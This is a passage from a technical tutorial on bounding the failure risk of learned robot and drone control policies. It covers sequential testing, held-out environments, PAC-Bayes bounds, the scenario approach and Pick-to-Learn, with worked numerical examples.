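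Sequential tests allow the tester to check the results after every flight. Snyder and colleagues built N-SCORE, a sequential test of whether a new policy is better than an old one. It keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1. The test chooses ξ, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the tester can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim.

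On success-or-failure data from an earlier study of robot manipulation, N-SCORE needed 1,488 of the 2,000 planned simulated trials and 388 of the 500 planned real trials. STEP, a test designed specifically for such data, needed 1,280 and 376. Both tests still require i.i.d. trials. They also compare two policies, so neither directly bounds the risk of a single policy.

The same idea works for a single policy. To show that its risk is below 1%, the tester starts a score at 1 and guesses the policy's true risk, say 0.1%. Each successful flight multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. If the true risk is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies. The tester can claim a risk below 1% with 99% confidence once the score reaches 100.

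| Failures so far | Flights needed, N fixed in advance | Flights needed, sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 509 |
| 1 | 662 | 765 |
| 2 | 838 | 1,020 |

The sequential test needs 50 more flights than the fixed one if there are no failures, but a crash on flight 300 doesn't end it, and the tester doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. The tester does have to guess the true risk before the first flight. A bad guess makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it.

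### Retuning after a failure

After a failed test, the engineer can usually see what went wrong, perhaps that the depth camera missed a thin branch, and fix the policy. But flying the new policy in the same environments proves little about its safety in unseen ones, because it has in effect trained on them, even if the engineer only changed one threshold by hand. The engineer can add the old test environments to the training data, but needs fresh ones to test the new policy.

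Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, because a team that retunes and retests at δ = 0.01 until a policy passes will eventually get a pass by luck. One remedy is to start at δ = 0.005 and halve it at every attempt, so that the sum of the δ values stays below 0.01 however many attempts the team makes. The first attempt at a 1% bound then takes 528 environments without a failure, the second 597 and the third 666, with each further attempt adding about 69. The team should also report how many attempts it made, because a reader cannot work this out from the final test.

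### What the held-out environments cost

The main objection to held-out testing is that the environments it uses cannot also be used for training. Paccagnan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a program that sorts handwritten digits into two classes. The program made more errors as they moved examples from training to testing, and the gap between the bound and the true error rate widened as they moved examples the other way.

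The objection matters little for a policy trained in a generated world, because another 459 courses require only new random seeds and some computing time, and none have to be taken from the training set. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for every combination of policy and noise setting. With that many episodes, the binomial bound is close to the measured failure rate. One of their policies failed in 0.81% of episodes, and its bound was 1.04% even after a correction for testing nine noise settings.

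A team with scans of 40 real buildings that keeps 20 for testing can get a bound no lower than 20.6% with 99% confidence. Testing on all 40 would lower this only to 10.9% and leave no buildings for training. If the team tests on 20 buildings and then retrains on all 40, the final policy may well be better, but the bound applies only to the earlier policy.

When new environments are hard to obtain, methods that train a policy and bound its performance on the same environments, or that combine a few real tests with many simulated ones, are worth considering. If new environments are easy to obtain, held-out testing is hard to improve on, because it works for any policy and its only statistical assumption is that the environments are i.i.d.

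## Training and bounding a policy on the same environments with PAC-Bayes

A team with scans of only 40 buildings would rather not set half of them aside for testing. PAC-Bayes lets the team use all N = 40 environments both to choose a policy and to compute a bound on its risk, but the bound includes a penalty that grows with how much the choice depended on those environments.

### Why success in training misleads

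A policy looks safer on its training courses than it is, for the same reason that the best of 20 checkpoints does. If 50 candidates all have a true risk of 10% and fail independently on the same 100 courses, there is about a 70% chance that the best of them collides four times or fewer.

Training a network also selects a policy, but from far more candidates, because every setting of the weights is a candidate. The Bonferroni correction accounts for 50 candidates by dividing δ by 50, but it doesn't work for continuous weights, which have infinitely many settings. PAC-Bayes replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how far apart two probability distributions over policies are.

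### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The *prior*, P₀, is a distribution over policies that the engineer fixes before seeing the N environments. The *posterior*, P, is the distribution the engineer chooses after seeing them. Before each flight, the drone draws one policy at random from P and uses it for the whole flight. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the engineer doesn't have to use Bayes' rule to choose P. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the bound holds for any prior, even a poor guess.

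The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far P has moved from P₀:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π) ln( P(π) / P₀(π) ), summed over all policies π

The KL divergence is zero when P equals P₀, and it grows as P concentrates on policies that have low probability under P₀. Suppose the prior gives each of 50 policies a probability of 1/50. A posterior split evenly between two of them has a KL divergence of ln 25, or about 3.2, and one that puts all its probability on a single policy has a KL divergence of ln 50, or about 3.9. Adding ln 50 to ln(1/δ) gives ln(50/δ), the same term that the Bonferroni correction gives for 50 candidates.

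For a neural network, P₀ and P are usually normal distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation σ and training moves the mean of one weight by Δ, that weight adds Δ²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence, so a move of one standard deviation adds 0.5. Veer and Majumdar's quadrotor network has 13,943 trainable weights. If the mean of each moved by one standard deviation, the KL divergence would be about 6,972.

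### Three forms of the bound

The theorem compares two averages. R̂(P) is the average cost in the N training environments, taken over policies drawn from P. R(P) is the same average over new environments from D, and with a cost of 0 or 1 it is the risk. For i.i.d. environments, costs between 0 and 1, and N of at least 8, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

kl( R̂(P) ‖ R(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / N

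The lower-case kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land on "failure" with probabilities a and b:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

The theorem limits how far the true average can be from the training average. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) states that a typical bound of this kind holds for all posteriors at once. The engineer can therefore try thousands of posteriors on the same environments and keep the one with the lowest bound, whereas selecting this way on an ordinary test set would invalidate the test.

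To get an upper limit on R(P), a computer can search for the largest value that still satisfies the inequality. This is the *KL-inverse* bound. Two simpler bounds follow from replacing kl(a‖b) with a smaller expression that is easy to solve. Write B for half of the right-hand side:

B = [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / (2N)

Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(b − a)², the *square-root* bound is:

R(P) ≤ R̂(P) + √B

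When b is larger than a, kl(a‖b) is also at least (b − a)²/(2b), which leads to the *quadratic* bound:

R(P) ≤ ( √( R̂(P) + B ) + √B )²

The KL-inverse bound is never looser than the quadratic and square-root bounds, which start from weaker inequalities. Those inequalities use the factors 2 and 1/(2b), which are equal at b = 1/4. Veer and Majumdar prove that the quadratic bound is therefore the tighter of the two when its value is below 25% and the looser when its value is above 25%. The two simpler bounds are still useful in training because they are easier to minimise. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the square-root bound, then report the KL-inverse bound for the resulting posterior.

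With N = 4,000, δ = 0.01, an average training cost of 0.18 and a KL divergence of zero, ln(2√N/δ) = 9.45, B = 9.45/8,000 = 0.00118 and √B = 0.0344. The quadratic bound is (√0.18118 + 0.0344)² = 0.212, or about 21%. The next table shows the bound for higher KL divergences, with everything else the same.

| KL divergence | Square-root bound | Quadratic bound | KL-inverse bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.2% | 20.7% |
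| 3.9 (one policy out of 50) | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| 40 | 25.9% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 400 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| 6,972 (every weight moved by one σ) | over 100% | over 100% | 93.2% |

With 4,000 environments, choosing one policy out of 50 loosens the bound only slightly, but moving every weight of a modest network makes it almost useless. If the KL divergence is zero, the posterior equals the prior, so the 4,000 environments contributed nothing to training and served only as a test set. A tester who knew this in advance could replace ln(2√N/δ) with ln(1/δ), which would lower the KL-inverse bound from 20.7% to 19.9%.

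### How the training works

The procedure of Veer and Majumdar keeps the KL divergence small by doing most of the learning before the N environments come into play.

1. **Split the data.** Reserve some environments for the prior and keep the other N for the bound. For the quadrotor, the prior received 480.
2. **Train the prior.** Learn a normal distribution over the network's weights from the reserved environments.
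3. **Draw a finite set.** Sample 50 networks from that distribution and give each a prior probability of 1/50.
4. **Measure.** Fly all 50 networks in all N environments and record each network's average cost.
5. **Weight.** Choose the 50 posterior probabilities that minimise the bound.
6. **Compute the bound** from the weighted average cost and the KL divergence.

The second step uses *evolutionary strategies*, a way of training by trial and error. The program adds random noise to all the network's weights and flies the drone, then subtracts the same noise from the original weights and flies again. It repeats this with 50 different noise samples in each environment and shifts the distribution towards the changes that lowered the cost. The method suits drones because a physics simulator does not supply the gradients that ordinary network training needs. It also produces a distribution over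 networks, which PAC-Bayes requires. Training the prior took about 22 hours on a rented cloud machine.

The weighting step takes about one second. With only 50 policies, the average cost is linear in the 50 probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem becomes a series of convex problems. In each of these, every local minimum is global, so a solver can come as close as the user likes to the best posterior. Putting all the weight on the policy with the lowest average cost minimizes the first term, while spreading the weight lowers the KL divergence, and the best posterior balances the two. Once the prior is ready, most of the remaining computing time goes into the measuring step, which requires 200,000 simulated flights when N is 4,000 and took about 27 minutes.

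Majumdar and colleagues also describe a version that does not require a finite set of policies. It uses gradient descent on the square-root bound to adjust the means and variances of a normal distribution over the weights. The average training cost is then an average over infinitely many policies, so the program has to estimate it from a sample, and the final bound must allow for the estimation error. In their example, they drew 30,000 policies and split δ = 0.01 into 0.009 for the environments and 0.001 for the sampling.

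### The ground vehicle and the quadrotor of 2020

Two simulation studies from 2020 showed that the method could give useful bounds for robots. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on a wheeled vehicle driving at 2.5 metres per second among cylinders. A sensor measured distances along 20 rays, and each policy steered by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so that near obstacles had more influence than far ones. The team chose 50 policies by hand from a grid of two parameters and gave each the same prior probability. The cost was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and δ was 0.01.

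The first three columns of the table give their results, with the true collision rate estimated from 100,000 further courses. For comparison, the last column shows the 99% binomial bound that held-out testing would give for a finished policy if it failed at the true rate in N new courses.

| N | PAC-Bayes bound | True collision rate | Held-out bound from N new courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% | 18% |
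| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 9% |

The PAC-Bayes bounds are close to what a separate test would give, even though PAC-Bayes used the same courses to choose the policy. If the team had only 100 courses and kept 50 for testing, four failures in those 50 would give a bound of 21.5%, compared with 17.8% from PAC-Bayes.

These figures also show the bias in training success. The bound of 17.8% with 100 courses implies an average training cost of at most 4.9%, although the true rate was 8.7%. Reporting the training average would therefore have understated the risk by almost half. With 10,000 courses, the same calculation gives a training average of at most 8.3%, which matches the true rate.

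The continuous version gave a looser bound. With ten adjustable parameters and 100 courses, it bounded the collision rate at 22.4%, while the true rate was about 7.5%. The extra freedom produced a better policy than the 50 fixed rules did, but the guarantee was weaker. The same paper applied this version to a neural network controlling a robot arm, and training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% for grasping new ones. The Parrot Swing's 88.6% came from the finite version.

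Veer and Majumdar described their results as the first attempt at such guarantees for vision-based planning with neural networks. Their simulated quadrotor used 50-by-50-pixel depth images to choose among 25 manoeuvres on courses lasting 12 seconds. They estimated the true average cost from 5,000 new courses.

| N | Bound on average cost | Form used | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | Square-root | 18.34% |
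| 2,000 | 22.99% | Quadratic | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | Quadratic | 18.43% |

The cost is lower for a later crash, so these figures are not collision probabilities. Quadrupling the number of environments tightened the bound by more than four percentage points but did not improve the true cost. The 50 networks existed before the program used any of these courses, so the extra courses could only help it choose among them. The pattern was the same for the wheeled vehicle, whose true collision rate was between 8.3% and 8.8% at every N.

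The penalty accounts for most of the remaining gap. With 50 networks, the KL divergence is at most 3.9, while ln(2√N/δ) is 9.4 at N = 4,000. More than two-thirds of the penalty would remain even if the program had learned nothing from these courses.

### The bound covers a randomly chosen policy

An operator normally installs one policy and keeps it, but the PAC-Bayes bound concerns the average risk over policies drawn from P. An average risk of 12% could come from a posterior in which half the draws have a risk of 2% and the other half a risk of 22%. The average is the relevant figure if the drone draws a new policy for every flight, but an operator who draws only once may get a policy with a 22% risk.

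*Disintegrated* bounds address this problem by limiting the risk of a single predictor drawn from the posterior, instead of the average risk over all draws, as *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) explains. It traces these bounds to work published in 2007. Their confidence level covers the randomness of both the draw and the sample. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes a version that replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of P(π)/P₀(π) over all draws, with the value of that logarithm for the drawn policy. For a policy whose probability rose from 1/50 to 1/2, the logarithm is 3.2.

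A team might prefer to install the average of all the networks in the posterior, because it involves no random draw. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) derives bounds for that predictor, with extra terms that vanish as the sample grows. These bounds rely on smoothness, which is a problem for flight because a tiny change in the weights can turn a near miss into a collision and move the cost from 0 to 1. Replacing the collision cost with a smooth function that is never lower could avoid this problem, but the bound would be looser.

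Another option is to let the predictors vote. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* bounds the risk of a single predictor in terms of the posterior's average risk and applies this to majority votes. Votes are harder to use in flight because the counterpart of a label is a complete rollout, which involves many manoeuvres. If 50 networks vote on every manoeuvre, the drone may follow a path that none of them would have flown alone, so their separate collision records provide little information about the risk of that path.

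A simpler method was available for the two 2020 studies. Both used 50 candidate policies fixed in advance, so the engineer could select the one with the lowest training cost and apply the Bonferroni correction. This replaces the PAC-Bayes term, ln(2√N/δ) plus the KL divergence, with ln(50/δ). Once N exceeds 625, ln(50/δ) is smaller than ln(2√N/δ) even without the KL divergence, and the best candidate's training cost is never higher than the weighted average. The Bonferroni bound is therefore tighter in these cases, and it applies to one fixed policy.

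Binomial tail inversion with a Bonferroni correction would also have given a tighter bound for the wheeled vehicle with 100 courses. Since the weighted training cost was at most 4.9%, the best of the 50 rules must have failed in four courses or fewer. Binomial tail inversion with δ/50 = 0.0002 gives that rule a bound of at most 15.8%, compared with the published 17.8%. PAC-Bayes has a clearer advantage for continuous families of policies, where there is no finite number of policies to divide δ by.

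### The bound depends on the prior

A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. However, the bound no longer applies if an engineer tunes the prior on the N environments. The KL divergence is then misleadingly small because the prior already reflects what was learned from them.

Veer and Majumdar warn that an uninformed prior could give a vacuous bound, so they set aside 480 environments to train a good one, which weakens the claim that PAC-Bayes avoids splitting the data. They also designed the quadrotor so that it tends to fly towards open space even before any training. A fixed filter scores each manoeuvre by the average depth where it ends, and the network only corrects those scores.

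However, the environments for the prior don't have to come from D. The team with 40 scanned buildings could train its prior in generated worlds, which cost almost nothing, and save every scan for the bound. If the posterior equals the prior and no flight fails, the KL-inverse bound with δ = 0.01 is 16.4%. If the team uses the scans to select one of 50 policies, this bound rises to 24.1%, while the Bonferroni correction gives 19.2%. Testing one finished policy in all 40 buildings would give 10.9%. With so few environments, the team should let the scans influence the policy only if it expects a large improvement.

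### The bound averages over environments

With PAC-Bayes, as with held-out testing, a low average risk can hide a kind of building in which the drone always crashes. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* extends the theory to risk measures that give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does, and derives both ordinary and disintegrated bounds for them. Like the conditional value at risk, these measures are likely to require more environments.

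*Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) gives a guarantee that averages over environments but holds for every disturbance in a stated set within each one. Majumdar and colleagues give a version of the PAC-Bayes bound for test distributions that differ from D by a limited amount.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

According to Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, some robot-learning researchers now compute a PAC-Bayes bound to certify a finished policy, while others minimise the bound during training. The 2020 studies did both, but some recent work separates the two.

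PAC-Bayes bounds can also be applied to controllers with guaranteed stability. *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024) describes its candidates with a formula that produces a stabilising controller for every setting of the parameters, so the optimiser can search for a low bound without losing stability. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses this approach to relate a controller's true cost to its results on a finite dataset, and reports better generalisation on synthetic and robotic tasks. For a drone, stability would mean that the controller doesn't make it tumble or drift away, but the drone could still fail to see a branch.

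Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, deal with the dependence between successive steps of a run. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good actions, and it usually learns from individual steps, which are not independent. Their bound concerns the *discounted return*, a sum of rewards in which a reward k steps later counts γᵏ times as much. For T runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R_max, the true average return is at least the measured one minus this margin:

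R_max × √( τ (1 − γ²ᴴ) [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2 / δ) ] / ( T (1 − γ²) ) )

Here τ (tau) is the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. With T = 1,000 long runs, γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 10, δ = 0.01 and τ = 10, the margin is 2.7 times R_max, compared with a highest possible return of 100 times R_max. Earlier bounds grew so fast with the length of the task that they guaranteed nothing in practice. The number of samples they required grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. Zitouni and colleagues reduce this to the first power, which is 100.

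Nobody knows the mixing time τ exactly for a complicated robot. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, and they warn that too low an estimate makes the bound too tight. A high estimate is safe but makes the bound looser. With τ = 1,000 in the example, the margin grows to 27 times R_max. Treating each run as one sample, as in the 2020 studies, would give a margin of 9.7 times R_max whatever τ is, so the new bound is tighter in this example only if τ is below about 125 steps.

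Their algorithm, PB-SAC, recalculates the bound every 20,000 steps and uses it to guide further training. They tested it on four simulated robots, including Half Cheetah and Ant. It performed about as well as the standard algorithm SAC, and its guaranteed return rose during training. PB-SAC moves its prior towards the current posterior as it trains, which would invalidate the bound if both came from the same runs, so it collects fresh runs for each update. Choosing the best of many such bounds still requires a correction for the selection. They also say that by safety they mean a reliable performance estimate, not obstacle avoidance. A drone could have a high average return even if it sometimes crashed.

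*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses PAC-Bayes only to improve training. It trains *diffusion policies*, networks that produce a sequence of robot actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. These networks can memorise their training demonstrations when there are few of them. PAC-DP adds to the training objective a term from the PAC-Bayes bound that keeps the weights close to their prior.

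The method helped most on a difficult task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. With 200 demonstrations, 140 of them used for training, success rose from about 40% to 74%. On two other tasks it fell, from 92% to 90% and from 76% to 70%, even though the network had become better at removing noise on both. Those figures use fixed settings. When Yeganegi and colleagues report the best of several settings for each task, PAC-DP matches or beats the ordinary diffusion policy on every task at 200 demonstrations, but choosing the best result afterwards favours the method with more settings to try.

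The falls in success are possible because the theory bounds the error in removing noise, not the robot's failure rate. PAC-DP does not provide a valid numerical bound even on the noise error, for three reasons. It multiplies the KL divergence by a factor between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, because the full penalty would overwhelm the training signal. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, but the loss PAC-DP uses has no upper limit. The theorem also covers weights drawn at random, while the robot uses the average weights. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises practitioners to verify the assumptions before applying any PAC guarantee. A method that uses the penalty only to improve training gives up the guarantee.

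A team could still train a drone with PAC-DP and then compute a bound from held-out flights, provided that it counts only independent flights. On a real robot arm, PAC-DP succeeded in all 200 executions, but these were 20 planned movements, each carried out ten times without new observations. If the movements were the independent units, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence would be 20.6%, the same as for 20 independent flights without a failure.

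## Using the scenario approach and sample compression

The PAC-Bayes penalty depends on how far training moves a distribution over policies. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, instead counts how many of the sampled environments determined the final design. If only ten of a thousand did, the other 990 are almost as informative as a held-out test, even though they were also used in training.

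### The convex theorem

A *scenario* is one sampled instance of the uncertainty, here one environment. In the original method, the engineer draws N scenarios and chooses the design with the lowest objective value among those acceptable in all of them. A theorem then bounds the risk that this design will be unacceptable in a new scenario.

Suppose an inspection drone must hover as close as possible to a wall in gusty wind. The engineer records how far it drifts towards the wall in 459 independent gusts and sets the hover distance to the largest drift. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of new gusts will push the drone into the wall. A held-out test of 459 gusts without a failure would give the same bound, although here the engineer used the gusts to choose the distance.

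Most designs have more than one adjustable number. The theorem covers d of them if the problem is *convex*. In particular, whenever two designs are acceptable in a scenario, every design on the straight line between them must be acceptable too. For convex problems with a unique best design, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that:

Pr[ R > ε ] ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

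The risk bound is the ε at which this sum equals δ. A held-out test with d − 1 failures uses the same sum, so a 1% bound with 99% confidence again takes 662 scenarios for two design variables and 1,307 for six.

The number d appears because, in a convex problem, at most d scenarios hold the best design in place. The hover distance depends only on the strongest gust, and the engineer could delete the other 458 without changing it. Engineers often use a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

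N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/δ) + d )

For the hover distance, this formula asks for 1,122 gusts, more than twice as many as the exact sum.

### Why the theorem does not cover a trained network

If the design is a neural network, every weight is a design variable. For a small network of 10,000 weights, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the simple formula gives (2/0.05) × (4.6 + 10,000), or about 400,000 environments. The exact sum reduces this to about 205,000, which is still far too many to scan.

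Even with that many environments, the theorem would not apply, because flying around obstacles is not a convex problem. One network may pass a tree on the left and another on the right, while a network with weights halfway between theirs hits it. Without convexity, the number of weights no longer limits how many environments can influence the result.

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) identifies a further difficulty with non-convex training. A scenario that the final design satisfies with room to spare may still have affected the design by changing the path of training. The engineer therefore can't find the influential environments by looking for those where the design barely succeeds. The direct method is to retrain on every subset of the data, but 1,000 environments have about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

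### Bounds from compression sets

The solution is to measure the data's influence on the policy after training instead of limiting it beforehand. A *compression set* is a subset of the environments from which the same procedure would produce exactly the same policy as it did from all N. The whole sample is always a compression set, but it gives a useless risk bound of 100%. Smaller sets give tighter bounds.

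A simple argument shows why the size of the compression set matters. Suppose an engineer names ten of 1,000 environments in advance and trains only on those. The other 990 are a test set, and a policy with a risk above ε passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁰. If the procedure picks the ten after seeing the data, the engineer must correct for every set it could have picked. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and the size could have been any number from 0 to 999. With a Bonferroni correction and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on the policy's risk is 6.4%.

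A newer theorem lowers this to 2.5% for procedures that have the *preference* property, which means that deleting environments the procedure did not select never changes which ones it selects. Ordinary network training lacks this property because removing one easy environment can change the order of the training data, and therefore every weight.

### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn, the method that Paccagnan and colleagues apply to control, puts a loop around any training algorithm so that the combination has the preference property. It starts from an initial policy and an empty training set:

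1. Fly the current policy in every unused environment.
2. If it passes all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the environment with the worst violation into the training set.
4. Retrain on the training set and return to the first step.

When the loop stops, the training set is a compression set. Deleting an environment that the loop never picked would not have changed the worst environment in any round, so the loop would have picked the same environments and ended with the same policy.

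If the final training set contains k of the N environments, the risk bound is the solution ε between k/N and 1 of:

(δ/N) × Σ [ (m choose k) / (N choose k) ] × (1 − ε)⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ = 1, summed over m = k, …, N − 1

The published code solves an equivalent equation that is easier to interpret. Imagine N independent flights that each fail with probability ε. Then:

N × ε × Pr[exactly k failures] = δ × Pr[more than k failures]

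For N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and k = 0, the bound is about 0.65%. With ε = 0.00645, the left side is 6.45 × 0.00155 = 0.0100 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.0100. The bounds below use the same N and δ.

| Environments in the final training set | Risk bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 13.7% |
| 200 | 24.9% |

Each environment in the training set loosens the bound slightly more than a failure in a held-out test would. Ten failures in 1,000 held-out flights give a bound of 2.0%, while a training set of ten environments gives 2.5%.

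The equation does not include the number of weights or a prior, and the guarantee applies to one fixed policy. It holds for any training algorithm used inside the loop, but an engineer who tries several algorithms or settings on the same environments has to divide δ by the number of attempts. With a training set of 20, ten attempts would raise the bound from 3.9% to 4.4%.

### Ranking flights by clearance

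Suppose a team has scans of 1,000 forest plots, drawn independently from the forests where its drone will work. It uses a vision-based policy, already trained in generated worlds, as its initial policy. This is allowed because the training did not use the scans. The team requires the drone to stay at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle.

For each flight, the simulator records the minimum clearance, which is the shortest distance between the drone and any obstacle. A flight fails if its minimum clearance is below 30 centimetres, and the plot with the lowest clearance joins the training set. Many early flights may end in a collision and tie at zero, but Pick-to-Learn requires a strict ranking. The team could rank earlier collisions as worse and break any remaining ties with a random number assigned to each plot before the first flight.

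The team must also make the procedure repeatable. Each plot needs its own stored sequence of gusts and sensor noise, so that the same policy always gets the same clearance there. The team must fix the random seed for training as well, since the argument requires the same training set to produce the same network.

If the loop stops with 20 plots in the training set, the team can claim with 99% confidence that the drone will come within 30 centimetres of an obstacle in at most 3.9% of new plots. The same bound applies to collisions. Training on 500 plots and testing on the other 500 would give a bound of about 2.6% if the policy failed in five of the test plots. Pick-to-Learn would need to stop at about ten plots to match that.

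Pick-to-Learn is more attractive when environments are scarce and the initial policy is good. For the team with 40 scanned buildings, the bound is 14.7% if the pre-trained policy passes in every building, 20.2% if one building is added to the training set, and 28.7% if three are. Training on 20 buildings and testing on the other 20 gives a bound of 20.6% if no flight fails and 28.9% if one does. Testing the pre-trained policy in all 40 would give a tighter bound if no flight failed, but if one did, the team would have no fresh buildings left to certify an improved policy.

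### Retraining costs and impossible courses

The loop trains a new policy every time it adds an environment. Building a training set of 20 plots from a pool of 1,000 takes 20 training runs and 20,790 simulated flights. If each run took 22 hours, as it did when Veer and Majumdar trained the prior, the training alone would take 18 days.

Paccagnan and colleagues point out that early runs are quick because they use few environments. Each run can also start from the previous network and take only a few more training steps. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the previous network depends only on earlier members of the training set. Adding several environments per round saves more time and gives a similar guarantee.

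Some environments may be impossible to pass, such as a plot where the only gap is narrower than the drone. The loop can still end, because the stopping rule applies only to plots that are not yet in the training set. But if 3% of the 1,000 plots are impossible, about 30 will join the training set, and each one loosens the bound. Training on them may also make the policy worse in other environments. If the training algorithm is so poor that every plot ends up in the training set, the bound is 100%.

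An extended version of the method lets the engineer stop while the policy still fails in some unused environments. The bound comes from the same equation, with k equal to the size of the training set plus the number of remaining failures. If the team stops with 20 training plots and the policy fails in 15 of the other 980, k is 35 and the bound is 5.9%. Continuing until the policy succeeded in every unused plot might have taken 50 training plots and given a bound of 7.8%, so stopping early can save computing time and tighten the bound.

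The team has to fix the stopping rule in advance, for example "stop when every unused plot passes, or after 20 additions". If it wants to choose the best stopping point after seeing all the results, it can divide δ by N. In the example, this lowers δ from 0.01 to 0.00001 and raises the bound from 5.9% to 7.3%.

### The control experiments of 2025

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with established methods on several simulated control problems. One comparison included conformal prediction, which uses separate calibration data to choose a limit that new cases rarely exceed.

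| Task | N | Pick-to-Learn | Established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the region where an oscillator ends up | 2,000 | Median area 0.36 | Conformal prediction 0.41; held-out testing 0.41 |
| Keep a linear system's cost below a limit | 128 | Risk bound 29.4%; true risk 16.4% | PAC-Bayes: bound 35.3%; true risk 17.9% |
| Fly a drone to a goal in gusts | 50 | Success rate of at least 64% | Abstraction: at least 38% |

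For the oscillator, a smaller region is a more precise prediction. Pick-to-Learn gave an average risk bound of 3.4%, which the other methods had to match. Pick-to-Learn used 200 points for its initial region, so this bound corresponds to a compression set of about 36 of the remaining 1,800. The comparison slightly favoured the other methods because they could try nine data splits and keep the best without correcting for that choice. Pick-to-Learn still produced a region more than 10% smaller, and new end states fell outside it less often across 20,000 repetitions.

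The comparison with PAC-Bayes used a controller with only two parameters and a uniform prior over a grid of 10,000 settings. A better prior might have narrowed the gap. The experiment did not include held-out testing, which would also have been competitive. If half of the 128 samples had been kept for testing, ten failures in 64 would match the true risk of about 16% and give a bound of 29%. Pick-to-Learn's advantage over such a split would depend on whether the other 64 samples were enough to design a good controller, and they may well have been for one with two parameters.

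In a harder task from the same study, two robots had to pass through a narrow opening without hitting each other or the obstacles. The controller was a neural network, and only the starting positions varied. Paccagnan and colleagues computed risk bounds for this controller, whereas the earlier PAC-Bayes study of the same task reported none, probably because of the computation required.

In the drone task, the aircraft had to reach a goal region within 64 time steps without entering forbidden areas. The established method, *abstraction*, divides the possible states into cells and estimates the range of probabilities of moving between them. Its guarantee requires ranges wide enough to contain the true probabilities with high confidence, which makes the method cautious. Pick-to-Learn also used abstraction to design its policies, but with a confidence of only 50%, because its own guarantee does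 not depend on the ranges being right. Its policies succeeded more often, especially with few samples.

This drone received its exact position and velocity, not images. The obstacles and starting point were fixed, and each sample was a sequence of gusts, so the guarantee covers new gusts in one known space. Paccagnan and colleagues say that the method extends without conceptual change to controllers that receive only sensor readings. That follows from the theorem, which places no restrictions on the policy, but none of their experiments involves a camera. It is still unclear how large the training set would grow for vision-based flight. Even if it flew well, a network that needed 200 of 1,000 environments to learn to recognise branches would have a bound of 24.9%.

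### When each environment is only estimated

All of this assumes that a single flight shows whether a policy passes an environment. When noise varies between flights, repeated flights can only estimate the policy's probability of success in that environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extended the scenario approach to this case, two years before the work on multi-task reinforcement learning that uses the same two layers.

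They train a policy on one group of environments and evaluate it on N others. For each of the N, they use sampled runs to compute a lower limit on the policy's success probability that holds with confidence 1 − γ. The lowest of the N limits becomes the guaranteed performance. The theorem bounds the probability that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

The difficulty is that some of the limits may be wrong. With N = 300 and γ = 0.0001, the chance that all 300 are valid is only 97.0%, already less than the 99% confidence that the final guarantee should have. The theorem therefore requires only K of them to be valid and treats the other N − K as possible failures:

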